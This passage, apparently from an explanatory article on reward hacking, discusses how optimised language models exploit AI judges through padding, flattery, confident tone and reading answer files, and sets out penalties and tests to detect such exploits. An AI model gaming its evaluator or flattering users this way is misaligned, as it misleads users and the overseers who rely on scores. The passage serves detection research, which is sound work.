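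A better aim is to remove only the undeserved advantage of long or flattering answers. For length, Fein and colleagues ask that a judge prefer correct answers to wrong ones equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that applies only when the user's belief is false and the answer endorses it. In the simple case with two fixed rewards, the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is r₁ − r₀. The penalty requires a detector that reliably identifies both false beliefs and endorsements of them, and an optimiser could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

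Correcting for one exploit can also affect another. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour flattery. But in their training experiment with a length penalty, sycophancy did not change significantly.

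### Tests for broad exploits

The most direct test is to add the suspected feature to wrong answers. For example, a tester can add 200 words that contain nothing new to each of a hundred wrong answers, then score both versions. If the padding raises the average score by one point, and correct answers score one point higher than wrong answers of the same length, the optimiser is rewarded as much for the padding as for being right. The same method works for a confident tone, praise for the user or a remark that the answer meets every requirement.

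The reverse test keeps the content fixed and varies the feature in both directions. For length, this means shortening correct answers as well as padding them, since an overcorrected judge will penalise necessary detail. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other features that are easy to count and vary, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type. For flattery, the test presents the same dispute twice, once from each person's side. A model that tells both people they were right has contradicted itself, and a tester can see this without deciding who was right.

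Trying the same move on unrelated tasks also helps to detect a broad exploit. Padding that raises scores on medical questions, travel advice and arithmetic is probably exploiting the judge, because the judge is what those tasks have in common. A correct narrow solution doesn't transfer like this. Fung's sorting function scores well because it puts lists in order, but it would earn nothing as an answer to a question about divisibility.

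The transfer test can mislead in both directions. A program that reads one particular answer file doesn't transfer either, so failure to transfer doesn't prove that a solution is correct. Good habits, such as defining symbols before using them, do transfer. We can distinguish these from exploits by returning to the wrong answers and checking whether the habit raises their marks. Defining the symbols in an invalid proof may make it easier to read, but a judge of validity should not give it a higher mark.

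A final check is to compare the judge with a different kind of evaluator. Fresh test questions expose stored answers, but not a bias in the judge that marks them, and another language model may share that bias. Known answers, a proof checker or an expert who looks for errors are better choices. These make mistakes too. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, a program that checked mathematical answers by fixed rules was right 67% of the time on a standard test of such checkers, against 94% for the retrained judge. The program is still useful here if its mistakes are unrelated to padding or stock phrases, and a person can read the cases where it disagrees with the judge.

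These tests need repeating after optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues prove that on a fixed set of answers, a correction can get identical results whether it removed a bias, moved it to another feature or made the answers worse. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to distinguish these three outcomes. They recommend applying the corrected reward to at least two different starting models, either in a short training run or by picking the best of many answers. One can then measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers.
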